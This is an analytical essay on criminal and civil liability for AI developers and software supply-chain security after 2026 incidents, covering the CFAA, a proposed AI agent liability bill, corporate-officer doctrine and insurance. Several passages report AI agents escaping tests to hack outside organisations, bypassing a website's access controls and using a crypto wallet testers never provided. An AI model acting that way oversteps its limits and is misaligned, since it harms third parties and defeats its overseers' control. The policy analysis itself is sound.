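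Economists generally prefer fines where fines are enough. Gary Becker pointed out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a fine moves money from one party to another, while prison costs the public money and takes the prisoner out of work. Shavell explained in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) that prison is still worth its cost mainly when wrongdoers could not pay a large enough fine or will probably escape detection. Many software firms could not pay such a fine.

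The threat of prison gets around the judgment-proof problem. The company with $30m declined to spend $2m a year on a guarded release system. Suppose its chief executive would go to prison if the company lacked the system and someone compromised its releases. Most chief executives would then buy the system, however little money the company had, because it would protect them from prison and the company would pay for it. For the same reason, they might overspend the company's money on their own protection, for example by approving a $10m system that prevented only $6m of harm. The threat can also push executives to abandon useful work.

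### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

The Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on 30 September about attacks by AI agents, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability together would give AI companies more reason to prevent such attacks.

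Hawley mostly spoke about compensation. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes his summary: "if you break it, you pay for it". But he also spoke of fault in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), where he describes an AI agent as a product and argues that its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. Murphy has been more direct about prison. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report on the senators' bill, has him arguing that hacking is a crime, that the companies behind the agents and their executives must be punished, and that executives might even go to jail.

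Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked the senators at the hearing to take any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replace the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he testified, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, treats this as summing up the whole case for holding the companies to account.

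Ohm's substitution shows how much conduct falls outside criminal law when a company gives a job to agents instead of staff. But it also adds a person who meant to break in, whom a prosecutor would lack if agents had done the work. Ohm told the senators that criminal law has a place but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit it. His proposals mainly concerned damages. He recommended strict liability where agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he also suggested letting consumers sue AI developers under the CFAA.

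The economist Dean Baker has compared AI developers' security failures to drunk driving. Drunk drivers rarely want to hit anyone, but they can go to prison because they chose to take the risk. The comparison is a good answer to the defence that nobody at an AI company wanted an attack, though it is less helpful in defining the offence. Nearly every US state sets the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%, so drivers can know in advance what the law forbids, and police can charge them even if they harm no one. AI developers have no comparable limit on how dangerous a test may be. A legislature that applied the comparison would have to set one, and punish developers for exceeding it even if no agent escaped.

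### What the CFAA requires a prosecutor to prove

Federal prosecutors already have the CFAA, which Congress passed in 1986. One of its broadest offences covers anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information. Three others concern damage, with these usual maximum sentences for a first offence:

- ten years for sending code or commands that intentionally cause damage
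- five years for intentionally breaking in and recklessly causing damage
- one year for intentionally breaking in and causing damage and loss, even without recklessness

So under the last two offences, a hacker can be guilty of damage he did not intend, but only if he intended the break-in. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet in 1988. He had designed it to spread quietly, but it copied itself faster than he expected and crashed thousands of computers. Morris argued that he never meant to do damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the worm to enter computers he had no right to use.

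OpenAI's agents, like Morris's worm, did things their makers had not foreseen. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside a sealed test. The Justice Department's CFAA policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not learn of the access until days after it ended.

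This is why Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Kiran Raj, another former senior department official, took a similar view in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), where he said that even if an agent acted intentionally, prosecutors would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company.

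Other former prosecutors are less sure. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent got loose and did substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Under the CFAA, though, recklessness supports a charge only if there was an intentional break-in. Zweiback's theory would therefore need a different statute, or a court willing to treat the agent's intention as the company's.

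The current heads of federal law enforcement have shown little interest in testing it. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law, but his promise leaves open what counts as a breach. As of 24 September the FBI had announced no investigation of the agent attacks. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI built its models to commit crimes, so Patel's approach would exclude the Hugging Face attack.

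The CFAA fails only when an agent breaks into a system and no human intended it to. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank is guilty under the statute, just as if he had used any other tool, and the White House has ordered prosecutors to pursue people who use AI this way.

### Whether repeated incidents prove knowledge

OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unprecedented" in July, but other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta said a misconfiguration had allowed a model to reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. At the hearing, Hawley listed attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Australian government.

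Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that these incidents change the legal position. In his view, only the company involved in the first incident could plausibly say it had not known what its agents could do. After a second, third or fourth, any company that let it happen again would at a minimum be acting knowingly. Jack Nelson, the security chief and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, made a similar point to Tucker using the example of a tiger in an unlocked cage, whose owner may not have wanted it to hurt anyone but knew that it could.

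Whether this is enough for a conviction depends on what a company must know. The Model Penal Code, an influential model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, ranks four states of mind. Applied to an engineer running a hacking test, they are:

- **Purpose:** the engineer wants the agents to break into an outside company.
- **Knowledge:** the engineer does not want this but is practically certain that it will happen.
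- **Recklessness:** the engineer is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it and runs the test anyway.
- **Negligence:** the engineer overlooks the risk, in a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take.

News of earlier attacks makes it hard for the engineer to claim ignorance of the risk. That moves the case from negligence to recklessness, which is more serious. It still falls short of the CFAA's requirement, because knowing that an attack could happen is different from knowing that it will.

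The size of modern tests makes the line less clear. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. If each agent independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking into an outside system, the chance of at least one break-in was more than 99.99%. A developer that knew these odds would be practically certain of a break-in without knowing which agent would do it or whose computers it would enter.

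Kenneth Simons, a law professor, argues in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing an activity will almost certainly harm someone is usually less blameworthy than knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person. A firm that builds enough bridges can be almost sure that some worker will die, but few people would call it a knowing killer. Courts would probably view an AI developer that took proper precautions the same way. They might be less forgiving if the developer knew the risk and skipped the precautions.

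Kajunju's argument also depends on dates, because an incident proves knowledge only if the right people knew of it before the later test. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the outage of 4 July did not grasp what another team had seen in late May. Prosecutors might show that the company as a whole had the relevant facts, though no single employee had put them together. US courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew, notably in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but they have been much less willing to find intention by combining several people's innocent states of mind.

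So Kajunju's reply weakens the companies' defence but does not establish a basis for charging them. It better supports creating a new offence based on recklessness, since after 2026 a developer could hardly deny knowing the risk.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the CFAA to cover people who did not intend a break-in. According to 葉, its three main parts deal with operators, developers and prosecutors.

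In 葉's summary, operators, the people or businesses that run agents, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. Read literally, this requires operators to know in advance that the agent will behave recklessly, which would be almost as hard to prove as intent. The clause may instead mean that operators knowingly run the agent and are themselves reckless about the damage. Roll Call's description of the senators' plan, under which users would answer for "reckless deployment", supports the second reading.

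The difference would decide many ordinary cases. A business might give a coding agent wide access to the internet and ignore two warnings that the agent has been probing other companies' servers. The business would be reckless but would not know that the agent will do damage, so it would be guilty on the second reading and probably not on the first.

A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The largest developers would nearly always meet the second condition, because they measure their models' hacking skills themselves. OpenAI was doing so when its agents escaped. Nearly every trial would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence claim. Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for "reckless design", which is a higher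 standard. If 葉's version is accurate, a developer could commit a crime without noticing the risk.

The developer clause would be a particular problem for companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. A court would have to decide whether safeguards that a user can remove are reasonable. If it decided they were not, the clause could effectively ban the open release of capable models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to impose such a ban.

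The final part of the bill would empower the US attorney general and state attorneys general to act against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the CFAA's hacking crimes. Including the states could matter more than anything else in the bill. Normally only federal prosecutors can prosecute federal crimes, so Patel's narrow view of whom to pursue could leave the new offences unused. State attorneys general from either party could ignore his view. But federal laws that give them a role usually let them bring civil suits, and it is unclear from the Chinese verb in 葉's summary whether this one would let them seek prison sentences. Covering attempt and conspiracy would do little to reach careless developers, because both crimes require intent.

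The bill would also have to address a sentence Congress added to the CFAA in 2001, which bars civil claims under the act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. Unless Congress changes it, victims could not sue a developer under the CFAA for weak safeguards, even if prosecutors could charge the developer.

Very little of the bill would apply to the attacks on LiteLLM. BerriAI's failure to cancel a key was an ordinary security lapse, and none of its own AI agents attacked anyone. The bill might cover whoever ran hackerbot-claw, the agent that took an access token from Trivy's repository, but the CFAA already covers an operator who sent it there on purpose. The bill also could not apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The AI LEAD Act's civil claims, however, could cover harm that occurred before it passed.

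Reports conflict on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had. Roll Call called the legislation upcoming the same day, and LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. The release is the best evidence of the four, and it suggests that on 1 October the bill was public but not yet before the Senate. There is no sign of a committee vote since. Even if the senators have filed the bill, they will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

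Criminal penalties for AI companies do have support in the Senate, however. In April the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, describes the bill as imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge minors to harm themselves. The version introduced in 2025 required knowledge or reckless disregard of the risk, and it set fines but no prison terms. The bill's progress is therefore weak evidence that senators would support jailing executives for carelessness.

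### Whether carelessness should be a crime

A conviction can take a person's money or freedom, and it also marks the person as blameworthy. Many lawyers think that only a conscious choice deserves this, and an engineer who never noticed a danger did not choose to impose it on anyone. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about threats posted on Facebook, the Supreme Court refused to read a negligence standard into a criminal statute that did not mention a state of mind. It reasoned that criminal conduct conventionally requires awareness of some wrongdoing.

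In *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility* (1961), the philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that we can fairly blame people for failing to think, even if they were unaware of the risk, provided that they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. One example is a railway signalman who forgets to change the points because he is playing cards. On this view, it is fair to blame a well-paid security team that ignores an alarm, but much less fair to blame an unpaid maintainer who looks after a package at night.

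American law already makes some careless acts crimes. Under the Clean Water Act, negligently discharging oil into a river is punishable by up to a year in prison. In 1994, a contractor's digger on a rock-clearing project beside an Alaskan railway struck an unprotected pipeline and spilled oil into a river. Edward Hanousek, who supervised the project, was off duty and at home, but a jury convicted him because he had failed to make sure that workers protected the pipe. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act requires only ordinary negligence, not gross negligence, which is the Model Penal Code's standard.

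Congress could probably make it a crime to be negligent about safeguards without violating the Constitution. It is less certain that this would be fair, because Hanousek's duty was much clearer. Everyone on the site knew where the pipe was, and earlier crews had covered it with railway material to protect it, whereas experts still disagree about how to contain thousands of AI agents. An engineer would have to choose safeguards in advance, but a jury would judge that choice only after a disaster, when the missing safeguard looks obvious.

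Criminalizing negligence could also make incidents harder to investigate. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's own report and from logs that it let outsiders read. If weak safeguards could send staff to prison, their lawyers would tell them to say nothing and the company to publish nothing, because any disclosure could be used as evidence of a crime. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, already worries that many incidents may never become public.

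A recklessness standard would avoid most of these problems. It would spare an engineer who made an honest mistake but still cover a manager who read a warning, understood it and carried on to meet a deadline. Congress could adopt it by changing a few words in the developer clause, and Hawley's public remarks suggest that he intended this standard. But prosecutors would need evidence of what the manager understood, and managers who expect this have a reason not to ask for warnings. Criminal law partly addresses this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when a person strongly suspects the truth and takes active steps to avoid confirming it.

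### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

In a large company the person who makes the mistake is often several levels below the person who set the budget. The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets prosecutors charge the senior person without proving that he took part in the offence or knew of it. It comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought medicines from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some shipments contained weak or mislabelled drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company, although nobody had shown he knew about those shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. The majority reasoned that consumers could not protect themselves from bad medicine, so Congress could put the burden on people who at least had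 the opportunity to find out about the problem.

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about Baltimore in January 1972, but inspectors still found rodents there in March. Park said he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975) because he had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Delegating the work is not a defense, especially if the same people have failed at it before.

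The judge fined Park $250, but later sentences have been heavier. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in jail each over a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences the next year. Prosecutors had agreed that neither man knew the company was selling contaminated eggs.

These facts resemble the 2026 cases in some ways. Users of software, like buyers of medicine, can rarely check what is inside, and OpenAI had a warning in early July, as Park had his letter. But prosecutors could not apply the doctrine under the CFAA as it stands. Dotterweich and Park were guilty because the food and drug law makes the shipment or storage itself an offence, regardless of intent, and the CFAA has no equivalent. Congress would first need to create an offence that requires no intent and, preferably, state that it covers responsible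 officers, as the Clean Water Act does.

Such an offence would also need a clearer standard than "reasonable safeguards". Park had to keep rats out of a food warehouse, and an inspector could see whether he had. The doctrine works best where a regulator inspects the premises and warns the company before anyone brings charges, and no US agency routinely inspects AI tests. Murphy talks of jailing executives, but the three parts of the bill that 葉 describes refer to operators and developers, which will usually be companies, and convicting a company does not automatically convict its chief executive.

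In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against overcriminalisation in federal regulation. The order described strict-liability offences as generally disfavoured and discouraged prosecutors from bringing criminal charges against people who did not know they were breaking a rule. Congress could still create a strict-liability offence by statute, but it would be relying on the Trump administration to enforce a kind of crime that the administration has told prosecutors to avoid.

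### Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

Two American cases dominate discussion of personal liability among security executives. Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when two hackers told the company they had copied data on about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified under oath in that investigation ten days earlier.

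Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report weaknesses, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed him. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and actively concealing it. On appeal his lawyers argued, among other things, that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there had been no felony to conceal. An appeals court rejected this argument and upheld both convictions in March 2025.

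Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge, William Orrick, imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He warned that the next defendant in such a case should expect custody. He also asked why prosecutors had not charged Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who had known about the payment. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that criminal penalties reach the people who make the decisions, since prosecutors charged the head of security but no one more senior.

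Tim Brown's case is more closely related to software supply chains. He led security at SolarWinds, a software company, when hackers inserted malicious code into updates for its network management product. About 18,000 customers installed the updates before the attack was discovered in December 2020, and the US government blamed Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, alleging that they had misled investors. Because the case was civil, Brown faced penalties and a possible ban from senior posts in public companies, but not prison.

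The SEC argued that the company advertised good security practices in a statement on its website while Brown and his colleagues privately described serious weaknesses. It also argued that the weak security violated a rule requiring companies to maintain proper accounting controls. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the accounting theory because the rule concerns financial records, not computer security in general, but he let the fraud claim over the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again.

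Many security executives conclude from these cases that the law punishes concealment but not weak security. Both cases fit that conclusion well. Uber had left a key to its data in code that the hackers could reach, but nobody charged Sullivan over that. The only claims against Brown that survived the judge's ruling concerned the company's public statements. A December 2025 prosecution also fits, in which the Justice Department charged a former manager at a government contractor with fraud for allegedly misleading federal agencies about a cloud system's security.

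There is at least one exception, in which a US regulator used an existing civil power to hold an executive personally responsible for neglecting security, without a fine or prison sentence. In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The FTC blamed Rellas personally for failing to put anyone senior in charge of security. The order requires him to set up a security programme at any sizeable consumer business he later runs.

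The pattern is also weaker evidence of what judges think of poor security than it may seem. Prosecutors can charge only existing crimes, and federal law has long punished lying to investigators and defrauding investors but has no general crime of leaving a system badly protected. If Congress enacted the developer clause of the AI Agent Accountability Act, the first prosecution under it could end the pattern.

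Even concealment is not always a crime. Sullivan obstructed an ongoing investigation and took active steps to hide the breach. An executive who kept quiet about a similar incident, when no one was investigating and no law required disclosure, would have committed neither offence. The White House task force's October warning against "delayed notification", which Stanciuc quotes, cannot make delay a crime. Under existing law, executives are most likely to be prosecuted for misleading an investigator or the public after an attack, and are unlikely to be prosecuted for ignoring the risk beforehand.

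## The case against new liability

Opponents of new liability doubt that courts can tell careless firms from unlucky ones and expect lawsuits to do harm of their own, though few defend careless security. They include technology trade groups, libertarian writers and many Republicans in Congress. The Trump administration mostly sides with them, despite Bessent's praise for liability, because it wants to rely on existing law and stop the states from adding to it.

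### When the attacker is a criminal or a foreign state

On 29 July 2026 Amazon linked attacks on four npm packages to a single North Korean group with "medium confidence". It believes the group wanted money. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes how the group tricked trusted maintainers of three packages, debug, chalk and axios, and then published malicious updates. Programmers download axios more than 100 million times a week. Amazon cites figures from the security firm Wiz showing that the attack on debug and chalk reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

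Opponents argue that a lawsuit over such an attack makes one victim pay another for a crime neither committed. Nobody can realistically collect damages from North Korea, so claimants would look for a company with money to sue. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Jenner & Block compares this potential shield to the one that protects gun makers. A 2005 federal law generally bars lawsuits against gun manufacturers over criminals' use of their weapons. The Supreme Court relied on that law in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) to reject Mexico's claim over guns that reached drug cartels.

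Gun makers needed a special statute because ordinary negligence law has long made some defendants pay for other people's crimes. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord had let security lapse while crime in the building rose. Courts reason that a crime does not excuse a defendant's failure to take a precaution when the risk of that crime made the precaution necessary.

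Pennsylvania's supreme court applied this to hacking in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen the data of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court let the employees sue. It held that the employer had a duty to store their data with reasonable care, and that the thieves' crime did not remove that duty. It also held that the economic loss rule did not bar the claim.

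But both courts relied on an existing relationship, the landlord's with its tenants and the employer's with its staff. A company that downloads a free package has no comparable relationship with the package's maintainer. The reply is therefore strongest against vendors with paying customers, and it is also stronger when the precaution was easy. A careful firm breached by a skilled state attacker should win a negligence case but could still lose under strict liability.

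A victim who wins in court may still recover only part of the loss, because many US states divide damages by each party's share of the fault, and some let a jury assign a share to a criminal who is not in court. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which was considering a $2m release system, faces a claim for the full $180m of outside losses, and the jury puts 80% of the fault on the hackers. The company would owe $36m, and the victims would bear the other $144m. Even if the company were certain to lose, the release system would save it only about $1.7m a year (3% of $56m), so it would not buy it. The EU's product directive avoids this result by making the maker owe the victim the whole amount.

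OpenAI could not raise this objection about the Hugging Face attack, because there is no sign that an outside criminal directed the agents.

### Judging security after the attack

In the worked example, the release system cuts the yearly chance of a compromise from 4% to 1%. No real company knows such figures. Engineers can count known flaws or check whether a firm follows a list of recommended practices, but neither gives the probability that Learned Hand's test requires. A jury would have to estimate it after an attack, when hindsight makes the attack seem more likely than it was.

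Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured hindsight bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told a second group that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and 57% judged the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

Recent malware makes the problem worse. AWS describes attackers who split one malicious program across several packages that each look harmless, so a scanner that checks each package separately misses it. Others publish a clean package that fetches instructions from a website, then change the website months later. Reviewers who approve such a package may have done their job well, but after the attack an expert witness can present the pieces together and make the connection look obvious.

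Industry groups also complain about vague standards. In the child-safety part of its framework, the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability" that could produce excessive litigation. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the trade association NetChoice has already cited the warning against an AI bill in Tennessee. The White House did not apply the warning to security failures, but the same complaint could be made about the phrase "reasonable safeguards" in Hawley and Murphy's bill.

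Courts have ruled on new technology without an agreed standard before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a radio was cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. At the September hearing, Ohm called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough", Roll Call reports. That flexibility also means a software company could follow normal practice in its industry and still lose.

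The law also guards against hindsight in some ways. Federal courts generally don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. For instance, LiteLLM's users could not prove that BerriAI was careless in March by pointing out that it adopted Trusted Publishers afterwards. A legislature could go further and set the standard in advance with a safe harbour.

Hindsight matters more for some failures than for others. BerriAI's staff had listed the exposed keys for cancellation months before the October attack, so a jury would need no hindsight to see that the master key was dangerous. OpenAI's decision to resume testing in early July is harder to judge fairly. The agents' messages look alarming to anyone who knows what happened on 8 July, but the people handling the outage did not understand them.

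### Whether lawsuits make firms hide failures

In a US lawsuit each side must normally hand over relevant documents, except for confidential legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for litigation (work-product immunity). After a cyberattack, a company's lawyers therefore often hire the investigators themselves, hoping these exceptions will cover the findings. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a forensic report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

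*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence on what lawyers do about this. It draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator said that fewer than 5% of cases produced a formal report, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

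Lawyers also try to avoid written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, a claimant could use the list after the next attack. But without a list, the client's engineers have less to show managers when they ask for money. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the client's defences had been good, so the worst failures tend to be the least well documented.

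Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. They also did not interview companies' in-house general counsel. But the UK offers some support for their explanation. Woods told The Stack that the extreme approach is much less prevalent there, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. The incentive remains in the US. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises clients that courts are more likely to protect an investigation if outside lawyers commission it.

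This is probably the opponents' best-supported objection, since more claims would give lawyers more reason to avoid written findings. It applies mainly to what firms do after an attack. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), people in the same study generally thought the benefits of preventing intrusions far outweighed the risk that the resulting documents would help a claimant. Fear of lawsuits may therefore do little to stop firms from buying security but make it harder for anyone to learn from their failures.

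OpenAI is a partial counterexample. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had described 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. Some entries would help a claimant. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it.

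Most of the incidents happened in May or June and did not become public until months later. OpenAI added four in October, all from June, but had not discovered three of them until August or September. The late discovery suggests poor monitoring more than concealment.

An earlier incident, involving a German wiki, is harder to excuse because outsiders disclosed it before OpenAI did. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. It conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a new framework. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary framework will be enough.

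Opponents can argue that OpenAI published so much because it had little to fear from existing law. But the delays are evidence against the idea that weak liability is enough to produce prompt disclosure. OpenAI was also under intense political pressure by then, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a less prominent company would do.

It would be better to require disclosure than to rely on firms' willingness to publish. Schwarcz and colleagues would keep incident-response work confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but require the firm to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Aviation already combines liability with openness. Airlines face large claims after a crash, and the National Transportation Safety Board still investigates and publishes its findings. Federal law bars claimants from using the board's reports as evidence in a damages suit, so they have to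 prove fault by other means.

### Large firms, small firms and useful products

Some costs of liability do not depend on a company's size. Suppose lawyers, record-keeping and basic insurance cost any AI developer at least $1m a year. That is 5% of the revenue of a startup with $20m in sales, and 0.001% of the revenue of a company with $100bn. A large company can also afford to fight a weak claim for years, while a small one may have to settle. The problem is worst for volunteers who maintain software packages. Critics conclude that a law aimed at the largest AI companies could protect them from competition.

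Critics also worry that new liability would lead developers to delay or abandon useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* makes this case against the AI LEAD Act, arguing that the bill would divert time and money that could go to "maintaining American AI dominance". At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst likewise stressed the need to keep up with China.

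However, bankruptcy limits how much a small firm can be made to pay. A startup that could never pay for all the harm it risks can therefore sell an equally risky product more cheaply than a large rival that would have to pay in full. Claimants' lawyers also prefer to sue defendants with money. Liability favours large firms overall only if the fixed costs outweigh these advantages for small firms, and a legislature can change the balance by exempting small developers, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does.

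The industry's lobbying also fits poorly with the theory. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that technology companies praised the White House for asking Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability. The largest companies would have less reason to want these laws overridden if they expected the laws to keep rivals out.

The worry that liability would keep useful products off the market is harder to dismiss, because no one can count the people a cancelled product would have helped. But Reason counts money spent on safety as money lost, and a country gains no advantage over China by skipping a precaution worth more than it costs. The argument is stronger where the law would make developers pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Studies of other industries disagree about how much liability slows innovation.

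### Insurance and moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. It arises whenever an insurer charges careful and careless companies the same premium.

Insurers usually respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) showed why partial cover can be the best arrangement when an insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. But the customer's share may have to be very large. In the worked example, if victims have an even chance of recovering their $180m, the release system is worth buying only if the company must pay roughly the first $93m of a claim itself. Few companies would buy a policy like that, and many could not pay their share.

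Insurers can also insist on precautions. Applications for cyber insurance commonly ask about backups, software updates and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics company, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said it did so only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

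Insurers need to know which precautions work to set good conditions, and the secrecy around incidents makes that hard. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers routinely refused to share written findings with insurers because they feared losing the legal protection for them. The opponents' objections about secrecy and insurance therefore reinforce each other, and mandatory disclosure would help with both.

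Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber insurers to exclude from coverage any losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. A theft for money, like the axios attack, would usually fall below that threshold even if the thieves worked for North Korea.

AI exclusions are newer. In 2025 the US insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional services. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies.

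An AI developer whose insurance excludes AI-related losses must bear them itself, which restores its reason to be careful. If the developer is small, though, the exclusion also means that victims can't collect from the insurer, the only party that could have paid them. Large developers can often set aside their own money to pay victims.

Insurance is only a limited objection to liability. Full cover at a flat premium can remove the extra incentive that liability gives a company to be careful. But the company still has its own losses to avoid, so it is no less careful than it would be without liability, and the victims get paid.

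### Foreign developers and open models

A US court cannot easily make a company in Shenzhen pay. The claimant first has to show that the court has jurisdiction over the company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey could not sue a British manufacturer there, because the manufacturer had not aimed its business at the state. Even if the court has jurisdiction, the company may have no assets in the US, and courts in its own country may not enforce the judgment.

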